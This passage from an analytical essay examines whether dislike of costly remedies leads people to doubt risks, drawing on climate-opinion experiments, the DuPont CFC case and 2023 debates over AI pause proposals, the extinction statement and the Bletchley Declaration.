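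This large and careful study is evidence against the view that people generally believe whatever saves them money. It isn't quite a test of solution aversion, because a donation is a small personal sacrifice and not a policy. Twenty dollars may also be too little to motivate self-deception, and an AI company facing a pause in its main business would have more at stake. But together with the role of zero-sum beliefs, the result suggests that a remedy's cost may not be enough on its own to make people doubt a problem, and that they may also need to object to the remedy on principle or associate it with their opponents.

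### Failed replications of similar findings

Several findings from the same area of research have replicated poorly. In 2011, Feinberg and Willer reported that people with a strong belief that the world is just became more skeptical about global warming after a dire message that offered no solution, and less skeptical after a dire message that did. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with both original authors on the team and did not find the same pattern.

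That failure somewhat weakens the case for solution aversion, because in the 2011 finding, too, mentioning a solution seemed to change whether people believed in the problem. But it also weakens the rival account that people deny climate change because it frightens them, since the 2011 finding was some of the best evidence for that account.

Appeals to conservative values have also had mixed results. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* reported that conservatives became more favorable to environmental protection when a message presented it as a matter of patriotism and similar values. In a preregistered replication published in 2026, Voit and colleagues ran two studies, and the conservative appeal did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives in either. In a separate preregistered experiment, three messages based on values such as loyalty to one's group also failed to reduce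 polarization.

Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) failed to replicate two more findings of this type. They repeated online experiments selected by a decision market, in which bets on how well each study would replicate determine which ones researchers repeat. *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, which tested whether comparing the environment with its past state wins conservatives over, did not replicate. Neither did *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018). A decision market doesn't select studies at random, so these two failures are weak evidence of how often such research fails in general.

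None of these experiments compared two remedies for the same problem, so none contradicts Campbell and Kay. But like the 2014 climate experiment, they tested the claim that a short text matched to a person's politics or outlook will considerably change what that person thinks about the environment. Such claims seem to have a poor record.

The largest study of this kind gave similar results. In 2026, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* compared ten well-known messages with a common control in a sample of 13,544 Americans. If the groups were equal in size, more than 1,200 people read each message, compared with the 18 and 22 Republicans in Campbell and Kay's two groups. Most of the messages worked, but they typically moved attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with similar effects on Democrats and Republicans. No message reliably increased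 donations of real money to environmental causes.

This is evidence against a large effect, whether or not Campbell and Kay's own message is one of the ten, but a small effect is still plausible. In 2014, one passage about green technology appeared to raise Republicans' belief by 47 points. An effect that large would be surprising, because the field's most cited messages raise belief by only a few points each and work about equally well on both parties.

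### How large the effect might be

Replications elsewhere in social science give a rough idea of how much to discount a published result. A project published in *Nature* in 2026 tried to replicate findings from 164 social-science papers and succeeded for about half of the papers. The median effect, expressed as a correlation (0 is no relationship, 1 is a perfect one), fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications.

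Among Campbell and Kay's 40 Republicans, the 33-point gap between those who read about green technology and those who read about emission limits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. If that correlation shrank in the same proportion as the median effect, from 0.25 to 0.10, it would fall to about 0.13, and the gap would be about 13 points. This is only a guess based on the average paper, and the true gap could easily be zero or 25 points, but 13 points fits the other evidence better than 33 does.

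A gap of 13 points would still matter in politics, but it would be very hard to detect in a small experiment. Researchers would need about 440 Republicans, 220 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The COVID-19 experiment had 206 in total. If half of them watched each video, a simple comparison between the two groups would detect an effect of this size only about half the time. Mixed results are therefore roughly what researchers should expect if solution aversion is real but modest, though noise and some luck might also produce them.

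A direct replication with at least 440 Republicans, plus a third group that reads the forecast without any remedy, would be easy to run and would resolve much of the uncertainty. It is odd that no one has run one yet, given how often people cite the idea.

### Do politicians reason in the same way?

Nearly all of this research is on members of the public, but policy depends on what politicians think. Politicians might be less biased, since they handle evidence for a living and have advisers to correct them, or more biased, since they have firmer opinions and more to lose by changing them.

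*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments on 954 Danish politicians and similar experiments on Danish citizens. The politicians had to interpret evidence about public services, such as satisfaction figures for a public and a private provider. The question had a right answer, which could conflict with a politician's preference for public or private provision. The politicians' existing attitudes strongly affected how they read the evidence.

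Baekgaard and colleagues found that politicians given more evidence relied more on their prior attitudes. They had expected more evidence to reduce this bias, because it should eventually become too hard to explain away. The result is hard to reconcile with Kunda's view that the need for a convincing justification limits motivated reasoning. Perhaps people practiced at arguing can find more support for their existing views when they have more evidence.

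Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, had people justify their conclusions, a standard way of making them more careful. Politicians who had to do so relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information in front of them, which made mistakes more likely. They also resisted this kind of correction more than members of the public did. One plausible reason is that politicians spend their careers defending positions to voters and party colleagues, so a request for a justification may prompt them to argue their side instead of checking the figures. If so, a public hearing where legislators must explain their views on a risk could be one of the worst places to change their minds.

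These experiments show that politicians are prone to motivated reasoning, but don't show solution aversion. The Danish politicians judged how well public and private services performed, a task similar to evaluating a remedy. Nobody asked whether the politicians thought a problem was less serious after hearing about a remedy they disliked. A closer test would repeat the design of the 2014 climate experiment with several hundred legislators.

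The effect may also be weaker on a new subject. Politicians have long argued over public versus private provision, and most have taken a side. A legislator hearing about loss of control of AI for the first time may have no settled attitude to defend, and may not yet know which remedies their party is expected to oppose.

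## Other explanations for the same results

People who rate a problem as less serious after reading about a remedy they dislike may have reasons other than wishful thinking. They may have inferred something from the remedy about the person giving the warning, or they may be following their party or using the survey to object to the policy. They may also want more proof before paying for an expensive remedy. A company that stands to lose money may dispute a danger that its own staff believe in. Each of these explanations predicts much of what solution aversion predicts, and most experiments so far lack the evidence needed to tell them apart.

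### Doubts about the person giving the warning

Suppose a campaigner has wanted for years to ban cars from a city center, and now warns that exhaust fumes there are causing asthma. A listener can reasonably give this less weight than the same warning from a lung specialist with no opinion on traffic, because the campaigner might have said it whatever the evidence showed.

Say the listener starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the fumes are causing asthma. The specialist would give the warning 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which measures how strongly the warning supports the claim. The campaigner would give the warning 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, a ratio of only 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence,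 is

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43.

| Who gives the warning | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Campaigner | 1.5 | 0.64 | 39% |

The listener is 24 points less convinced by the campaigner's warning than by the specialist's, even without motivated reasoning. A proposed remedy can have the same effect by revealing what the speaker wants. A Republican who reads a warming forecast followed by a call for emission limits may conclude that the people behind the forecast favored regulation all along, and discount it. This could explain the result of the 2014 climate experiment.

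Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, raise this problem for research on climate opinion in general. Two people who want the right answer can react differently to the same finding because they trust different sources. Someone who rejects the finding because it is unwelcome may give the same answers as someone who distrusts the source. Researchers therefore can't tell which is happening from an experiment that shows only that Republicans and Democrats respond differently to a text.

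An experiment could separate solution aversion from suspicion of the scientists' motives by having someone else propose the remedy. If scientists with no known view on policy forecast the warming and an unconnected politician proposes emission limits, the limits are no evidence of the scientists' motives. Reasonable readers should then keep their estimate of the warming the same, but solution aversion predicts that readers who dislike the limits will still lower theirs. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues came fairly close to this design in their geoengineering experiment, which presented the remedy in a news article and the evidence in an account of a study. But their readers may have thought of climate scientists as a single group with a single agenda.

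Researchers can also check whether reassuring information about a speaker raises belief. A listener who thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the specialist or the campaigner should put the chance at 48% after the warning. That figure should fall to 39% if the listener learns the speaker was the campaigner and rise to 63% if it was the specialist. The 48% is a weighted average of the other two figures, so under Bayes' rule a listener whose belief would fall on one discovery must expect it to rise on the other.

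Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, tested both ideas in survey experiments with about 6,500 Americans. In the main experiment, people read part of a political speech for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, and for some of them the speech also took a position on abortion. After a speech in favor of the agreement, readers who disagreed with the speaker about abortion were 13 points less likely to support it than readers who saw only the trade passage. After a speech against the agreement, they were 20 points more likely to support it. Agreeing with the speaker about abortion made no detectable difference in either case. Bonomi found a similar one-sided effect, of 8 points, when the speech combined a tax proposal with a ban on adoption by transgender people.

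This counts against a purely Bayesian explanation, though it doesn't quite rule one out. If readers had already assumed that the speaker shared their view of abortion, confirmation would have told them little. Treating support for the agreement as a rough measure of belief, readers would have had to be roughly 84% sure of the speaker's view for the speech supporting the agreement, and 97% sure for the speech opposing it, to produce Bonomi's estimates. The estimates are noisy enough to allow lower figures, but such confidence would be strange in a country so divided on abortion. Bonomi's own explanation is that an attack on people's moral values makes them identify more strongly with their group and move away from whatever the other group seems to think.

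The effect disappeared when Bonomi attributed the abortion and trade passages to different sources, so it depended on the speaker. If warnings about a danger work the same way, a disliked remedy would hurt a warning only when the same person offered both, which is not what solution aversion predicts. But warnings may work differently, because a remedy is tied to its problem whoever proposes it, while abortion has nothing to do with trade. Bonomi also measured support for a policy, not belief in a danger.

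### Party cues

Robert Inglis, a Republican from South Carolina, called climate change "hooey" during his first six years in Congress. He later said that he hadn't looked into the science and was against it because Al Gore was for it. On this account, his doubts came from a party cue, not from the cost of a carbon tax.

For *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) surveyed about 1,000 Americans in 2014 and another 1,000 in 2016. They asked whether climate change was happening, whether humans were largely responsible, whether it was dangerous and whether cutting emissions would reduce it. Averaged across these questions, 70% of Republicans in 2014 and 63% in 2016 were on the believing side. Disbelief therefore can't be the whole reason that Republicans oppose climate policy, whether or not solution aversion causes the disbelief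 that does exist.

In the 2014 survey, Van Boven and colleagues described one of two carbon-pricing policies to each respondent. One was cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits. Americans mostly associate this policy with Democrats. The other was a carbon tax with matching cuts in other taxes, which some prominent conservatives had championed. The researchers also varied whether they presented the policy as proposed by Democrats in Congress and opposed by Republicans, or the reverse.

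On a scale from −3 to +3, Republicans' average support was 0.67 when their own party proposed the policy and −0.07 when Democrats did. Democrats' average support was 1.45 for their own party's proposal and 0.85 for a Republican one. Participants liked the carbon tax slightly more than cap-and-trade, but this preference was no stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. That counts slightly against solution aversion, which assumes that people react to a remedy's content. But both policies would make emitting carbon more expensive, and neither resembles the profitable green technology in Campbell and Kay's experiment.

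The experiment shows that party cues affect support for a remedy, but it can't show whether they affect belief in the problem, because participants answered the questions about climate change before they read about the policy. In their *Reply to Weber (2018)*, Van Boven and colleagues accept that dislike of climate policy may reduce belief in climate change, as Campbell and Kay proposed, as well as result from disbelief. But they found that the sponsoring party still affected support after they accounted for belief. Among Republicans, 39% opposed a policy from Democrats and 21% opposed one from their own party.

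Researchers could separate party cues from solution aversion by using the same combinations of policy and party and asking participants about the problem afterwards. If solution aversion affects belief, Republicans who dislike emission limits should doubt global warming more after reading about such limits, even when Republicans propose them. If only party cues matter, Republicans' belief in global warming should depend only on who proposes the policy.

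Some evidence suggests that party cues do not fully explain the results. In the 2014 air pollution study, the response to the remedy varied even among Republicans. Bonomi's effect was at least as strong among independents as in the full sample. It was 11 points among people who favored abortion rights when the text said the speaker belonged to no party. However, people may still guess the speaker's party from the rest of the speech.

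### Answers that express opposition to a policy

Someone who has just read about a carbon limit and hates the idea may be unable to say so if the survey asks only about global warming. They can object by answering that warming is not a serious problem, without having changed their mind about it.

People don't always say what they think about political subjects. Inglis told Van Boven and colleagues about a talk he gave on climate change at a Republican conference in Utah. Nobody asked a question, but people told him in private that something had to be done. He thought they were afraid that a "loudmouth" in the crowd would attack anyone who seemed to agree with him. People are under less pressure in an anonymous online survey than in a room full of colleagues, but they may still answer as they think a good Republican or Democrat would.

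People may also be wrong about what their own side thinks. Participants in the 2014 survey guessed that the average Republican's support for a carbon price proposed by Democrats would be −0.82, when it was actually −0.07. A Republican who expressed strong opposition out of loyalty could therefore be expressing more opposition than the average Republican does.

A simple check is to ask participants for their opinion of the remedy before asking about the problem. If they can object to emission limits directly, they have less reason to do it through a question about temperature. A more demanding check is to pay people for accurate forecasts, so that a protest costs them money. This would not have worked in the COVID-19 experiment of September 2020, because both of its scenarios were hypothetical and there was no single correct answer. Had it asked for a forecast of actual deaths by the end of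 the year, the answer would have been known within four months.

If a remedy still affected people's forecasts when they were paid for accuracy, that would be good evidence that it had changed their beliefs. If the effect disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the payment might have stopped people from answering in protest or corrected a real bias by giving them what Kunda calls an accuracy goal.

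No one can run this check on a legislator's speech. Timothy Wirth, a former Democratic senator, told Van Boven and colleagues that members of Congress base their votes more on their constituents' positions than on their own beliefs. If the same is true of what they say in hearings, a politician who calls a risk exaggerated may mainly be reflecting voters' views.

### Asking for stronger evidence

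People tend to check bad news more thoroughly than good news. In a 1992 experiment by Ditto and Lopez, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for an enzyme deficiency. Some believed the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others believed it would turn green if they didn't. It was ordinary paper and never changed color. Participants who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

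Seeking more evidence before accepting an unwelcome result can be sensible. Watching a paper test strip for another minute takes little effort and may spare someone worry about an illness they don't have. A legislator may likewise want a second report before halting an industry, but that doesn't justify giving the first report less weight.

Suppose the legislator initially thinks there is a 30% chance of danger and commissions a report that has an 80% chance of being right, whether or not there is a danger. The report finds a danger, which raises the estimate to 63%. The legislator then commissions a second report of the same quality, which finds no danger. Two equally reliable reports that disagree cancel out, so the estimate should return to 30%. If the legislator ignores the first report, the estimate drops to about 10%.

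This habit would also make false reassurance more common. If the danger is real, a single report misses it 20% of the time. A legislator who asks for a second report only when the first is unwelcome, and then relies on the second, is wrongly reassured 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). A legislator who counted every report could ask for any number without this problem.

Researchers could separate caution from solution aversion by asking participants how likely the danger is, and then how likely it would have to be before they would support the remedy. A costly remedy should raise the second answer. If it lowers the first, caution doesn't explain why. Campbell and Kay's temperature question asked for an estimate, so caution shouldn't have affected the answers much. It could have more effect on answers about how "serious" a problem is, since people could take that to mean "serious enough to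 act on".

### When a company has money at stake

A company can dispute a finding it believes, because doubt can delay regulation and the delay can be worth a great deal of money. Van Boven and colleagues cite research by Supran and Oreskes on ExxonMobil, which widely acknowledged in its internal communications and scientific publications that humans were warming the planet, while it bought space in the *New York Times* to cast doubt on the idea. This looks like strategy rather than solution aversion, because the people who wrote the internal documents seem to have believed the problem was real.

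DuPont's case is harder to interpret, partly because the company eventually relented. DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans. In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. A DuPont vice president told Congress that the idea was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990).

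In June 1975, DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making the chemicals blamed for ozone loss if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard. But about two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". Both statements appear in a position paper by Greenpeace (1997), which is not a neutral source on the chemical industry. Smith (1998), who examined the ethics of DuPont's strategy, also writes that from 1975 to 1986 DuPont led the industry's opposition and denied that the science justified cuts.

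DuPont then began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them.

The science had advanced by 1986 but was not settled. Researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and scientists were still arguing about its cause. Some of the most direct evidence came on September 16, 1987, about a year after DuPont began supporting limits, when a NASA aircraft flew into the hole. Its instruments recorded about 500 times the normal level of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, while ozone levels fell sharply, according to C&EN (1988).

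DuPont's business prospects had changed too. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that promising alternatives already existed, so international regulation offered DuPont a new and more profitable market. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, similarly reports that executives realized limits on CFCs would raise their price and push customers toward the alternatives.

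The company also faced possible regulation at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to act on CFCs, and a settlement required the agency to decide about domestic production by 1986. As NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* points out, rules that applied only in the United States would have put American companies at a disadvantage. An international treaty would also restrict their foreign competitors.

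New science does seem to explain the timing of the second change. According to Greenpeace, DuPont's chairman wrote on March 4, 1988, that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Within three weeks, too soon for the substitutes to have improved much, the company announced that it would end production. In between, a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported on changes in the ozone layer since 1969, and the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* presented this report as the "important new information" behind the reversal.

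Embarrassment may have contributed to DuPont's decision. Three senators had recently written to remind the company of its old promise, although company officials denied that this affected the decision, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont gave no timetable for ending production, so the announcement committed it to less than the headlines suggested.

Both the science and the substitutes seem to have influenced DuPont. Because substitutes seemed close and regulation likely, the company had reason to accept limits before the evidence was clear. Stronger evidence then moved it from limits to a complete phaseout. Without the substitutes, it might well have responded to the NASA panel by asking for another study.

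None of this shows what DuPont's managers privately believed. A manager in 1975 might sincerely have found the ozone theory absurd because accepting it would have been ruinous, and found it more convincing in 1986 because the company had something else to sell. That would be solution aversion, and it predicts the same timing as a deliberate strategy. Internal estimates of the damage to the ozone layer would help distinguish the two explanations. Managers following a strategy would have acknowledged in private the danger they disputed in public, whereas managers with solution aversion would have doubted it in private too.

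DuPont's actions are less informative. Greenpeace says the company suspended its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan became president, when the threat of regulation had receded. Managers would have done that if they thought the danger was imaginary, or if they believed in it but cared only about profit.

### An accusation that both sides can make

People who say their opponents deny a danger because they dislike the remedy can expect to be accused of exaggerating it because they like the remedy. Knowing each side's politics doesn't easily settle which accusation is right. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, for example, reports that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to deny scientific findings that conflict with their attitudes. The accusation is also too easy to make, since one can nearly always think of something a person gains from holding a view. Self-interest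 doesn't explain much if it can account both for an AI executive playing down a risk and for the same executive playing it up to make the product sound powerful.

MacCoun (1998) observes that people who call someone's work biased are usually accusing them of breaking the norm that scientists should set aside their own prejudices. But MacCoun's list of norms, which comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, also includes judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Dismissing an argument because of its author's motives breaks this second norm, and a person with an obvious motive may still be right. Motives are reasonable to consider when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on, as in the asthma example, but they matter much less when the listener can examine the evidence directly.

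The accusation is testable only if the accuser says which remedy would change the other side's estimate of the danger. If officials' dislike of slowing frontier development makes them doubt that people could lose control of AI, they should rate the risk higher when the only proposed remedy is cheap monitoring. Campaigners who exaggerate the risk because they want a slowdown should rate it lower when the proposed remedy is one they would hate, such as handing all frontier development to a single military project. A fair experiment would give both groups the same evidence from the same neutral source, attach no party to the remedy, and include participants who read about no remedy. The researchers would also have to decide, before seeing any answers, how large a change would count.

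## The remedies attached to AI risks in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute warned about AI and asked for a pause in development. In May, another American nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, warned that AI might cause human extinction but proposed no particular remedy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the May statement. This does not show that the proposed pause made them less willing to believe in the danger, because the two appeals also described the problem differently and people can refuse to sign a letter for many reasons.

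### A letter with a pause and a statement without one

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they didn't stop quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared, audited safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The dangers the Institute cited ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

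The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for was narrower than it sounded. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling existing systems and continue most of their research. The pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, and very few developers could train anything larger than GPT-4. Although the pause was the best-known remedy for loss of control, it was also meant to address misuse. The Institute cited researchers who had shown in 2022 that a model for designing drugs could design biochemical weapons.

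The letter made seven other proposals, including a new regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, outside auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Most of the seven would have let frontier development continue, but the pause got the attention, and Fortune (2023) reported the letter as a call for a six-month moratorium.

OpenAI had already accepted something similar in principle. The Institute quoted the company's earlier statement that it might be important "at some point" for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and replied that the point had arrived. On paper, then, the two organizations disagreed about timing, though it is easy to support a burdensome remedy before it takes effect.

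The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help. According to a news report reposted by techyes, the text was also short so that as many people as possible could accept it. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

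The statement suggested some remedies indirectly, since its mention of pandemics and nuclear war brings treaties and inspections to mind. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the same level of effort that countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Such an effort could be far more restrictive than a six-month pause, but nobody who signed the statement had to endorse any particular version of it.

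### What the signatures can't show

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, signed both. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety announced it in May, so leaving out the remedy was not enough to get the leaders of every large developer to sign.

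If anything, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are counterexamples to solution aversion. They declined to support a pause and two months later signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, as someone would who thought the danger was real but the remedy was wrong. The pause letter may have lowered their private estimates of the risk, but their signatures in May are not evidence that it did.

The AI companies may not have disliked the idea of a pause. Suppose two companies each gain 5 if both pause and 4 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and its rival gains 8. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. The Future of Life Institute suspected that the AI companies were in this position and would welcome a pause if their competitors had to stop too. An executive in that position might still refuse to sign a letter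 that other companies could ignore.

In the letter, the Institute also accused AI companies of being in "an out-of-control race" and wrote that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". An executive who feared extinction could have accepted the pause but objected to the accusation. Because the letter contained both, nobody can tell from the missing signatures which one kept executives from signing.

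To sign the March letter, a person also more or less had to believe that the next generation of models might be dangerous. The May statement gave no date or probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% over fifty years could reasonably sign it and still see no reason to stop training in 2023.

The signature counts also don't show whether the pause attracted people. The pause letter had 31,810 signatures by August 2026, about 90 times the 350 or so that the extinction statement had at its launch. But anyone could add a name to the letter on the Institute's website, and some people added other people's names as a prank or for worse reasons, while the Center confirmed each signatory of its statement by email or personal contact.

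Politicians can evidently stay interested in a risk even when the warning about it comes with a very unpopular remedy, as the pause letter did. Solution aversion would lead us to expect the opposite. The pause did not happen, but the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. In the six months after it appeared, the European Union strengthened its draft AI law, Congress held hearings and the White House called emergency meetings. The Institute has an obvious interest in taking credit, though, and ChatGPT would have made politicians pay attention anyway.

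### Critics who rejected the risk and the regulation

Three prominent critics rejected both the fear of extinction and the regulation proposed in response. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement. Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who teaches AI online and invests in AI startups.

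They doubted the danger for quite different reasons. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and can't want anything. He also complained that people who feared this outcome offered no testable hypothesis and could not say what would prove them wrong.

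LeCun argued from the state of the technology. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that a child can easily learn to clear a table and load a dishwasher, while AI had not reached the level of a domestic robot (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). In October, he told the Financial Times that debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat, according to ForkLog's *Meta says AI fears are ‘premature’*. Unlike Andreessen's argument, this one leaves room for LeCun to change his mind as the technology improves.

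Ng wrote in June 2023 that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that he would talk to people who thought it could. In 2015, he had already compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so the pause proposed in 2023 can't have caused his doubt, although it could have strengthened it.

The three sounded much more alike on regulation. LeCun called rules on AI research "incredibly counterproductive" and accused their supporters of seeking "regulatory capture", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He meant that big companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. He also warned, in a post addressed to Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, that regulation could leave a few companies in control of AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. Ng said that people had combined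 two bad ideas, the fear of extinction and burdensome licensing, into a "colossally dumb" policy, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Andreessen wanted companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

LeCun and Ng were open to some regulation. LeCun told the senators that Meta would welcome working with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng wanted governments to regulate AI applications, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying models alone.

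One can read all this as solution aversion, since people who disliked the regulation also doubted the danger. Andreessen comes closest to saying so. When he discusses killer AI, he soon turns to the remedies, which he says range from a ban on development to airstrikes on data centers. He then calls the people who want them so extreme that he feels free to question their motives. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, so the prospect of political action prompted him to write about the danger.

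But Andreessen might also have reasoned that people who propose airstrikes have poor judgement, so their forecasts are unreliable. People with no stake in the industry reached the same conclusion about extinction. In scathing notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs accuses him of calling names instead of arguing, yet Jacobs also sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. Jacobs has no money in AI and seems to despise the people who do, so dislike of regulation is unlikely to explain his doubt.

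The critics' views on misuse are more informative, because some of the remedies proposed for it would also have cost them a lot. Andreessen considered a ban on AI as a way of stopping criminals and terrorists, and concluded that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. He still wrote that AI would make it easier for bad people to do bad things, "no question". Ng knew that some people in the United States wanted to restrict open-source AI so that hostile countries could not use it for war. He wrote that he would hate to see AI used that way, but that preventing it did not justify slowing AI down. Both men accepted the danger even though they disliked the remedy, which suggests that an expensive remedy was not enough to make them deny a danger.

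A defender of the solution aversion account could reply that misuse also had remedies that would cost industry little. Andreessen proposed enforcing existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and using AI for defense, so he could admit the danger without conceding a ban. In an experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, people who favor free enterprise may similarly have trusted climate research more once they had heard about geoengineering as well as emission limits. But loss of control had such remedies too, and LeCun, who was content with testing standards, still thought it premature to discuss existential risk a month later.

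In his essay, Andreessen also dismissed the risk that AI would spread hate speech and misinformation, although filters on output are a targeted control that most developers could afford. He objected that "thought police" would decide what AI could say, so the coercion seems to have bothered him rather than the cost. He ranked highest the danger that China would win the race to dominate AI, and his remedy was to let American companies build as fast as possible. If he rated the Chinese threat higher because he liked this remedy, that would be solution attraction, but he may simply have been more afraid of China.

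Ng wrote in November 2023 that few senior people in the US government thought extinction was a realistic risk. The subject tended to produce "eye-rolls", he reported, but they were worried about disinformation. This is direct evidence for the hypothesis's second claim, that officials give loss of control less weight than misuse, though it comes from a single witness who also doubted the extinction risk. He found European officials more concerned about extinction. The European Union was also considering stricter rules for the companies that build large models, which Ng thought onerous, so greater concern and more burdensome remedies went together there.

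### What governments agreed at Bletchley

In November 2023, the United Kingdom held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognized that substantial risks could come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and that either could cause catastrophic harm.

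Neither misuse nor loss of control came with a costly remedy. The governments promised to study the dangers together and to build policies that suited each country, with more transparency from developers, better tests and public research. They said they should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and they did not commit anyone to slowing down. They also didn't assign a separate remedy to each risk, since safety testing was supposed to help with both.

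If costly remedies make officials doubt the risk of losing control of AI, they should be willing to acknowledge that risk in a text that calls for no such remedies, and they did so in the Bletchley Declaration. But the declaration's mild wording explains their agreement equally well. "Issues of control" could cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction, so a government could accept the phrase without believing that people might permanently lose control of AI. Some governments would surely have refused to sign if the British hosts had added a pause to the draft, but that would have shown only that they opposed a pause.

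### Ten remedies and their cost to the industry

The hypothesis's first premise is that the remedies for the two risks differ in cost. The table below lists ten proposed remedies. The costs are rough judgements, since most of the remedies could be mild or severe depending on the details.

| Remedy | Risk it mainly addresses | Who pays | Does it slow frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on training | Loss of control, also misuse | Leading developers and their investors | Yes |
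| Limits on computing power | Loss of control, also misuse | Leading developers and chip makers | Yes, if they cap training |
| Licensing of developers | Both | Developers, especially small ones | Possibly, if licenses are slow or hard to get |
| Outside evaluation | Both | Developers or governments | A little, or a lot if release depends on the result |
| Incident reporting | Both | Developers, mostly in staff time | No |
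| Alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) | Loss of control | Governments, donors and developers | No, and it may speed it up |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Misuse | Companies that make DNA to order, and their customers | No |
| Customer checks | Misuse | Sellers of AI, computing power or DNA, and their customers | No |
| Restricted access to dangerous capabilities | Misuse | Developers, who lose some sales, and legitimate users | Hardly, since it limits sales and not training |
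| Limits on open-weight release | Misuse, also loss of control | Developers that publish their models, and whoever builds on them | Partly, for those developers |

The remedies that address only misuse cost frontier developers little, and the most expensive ones are usually associated with loss of control. This division is only rough, because most of the remedies address both risks. A pause, for example, would also prevent misuse of the models it stopped developers from building. And alignment research, the only remedy that addresses loss of control alone, also costs the industry little.

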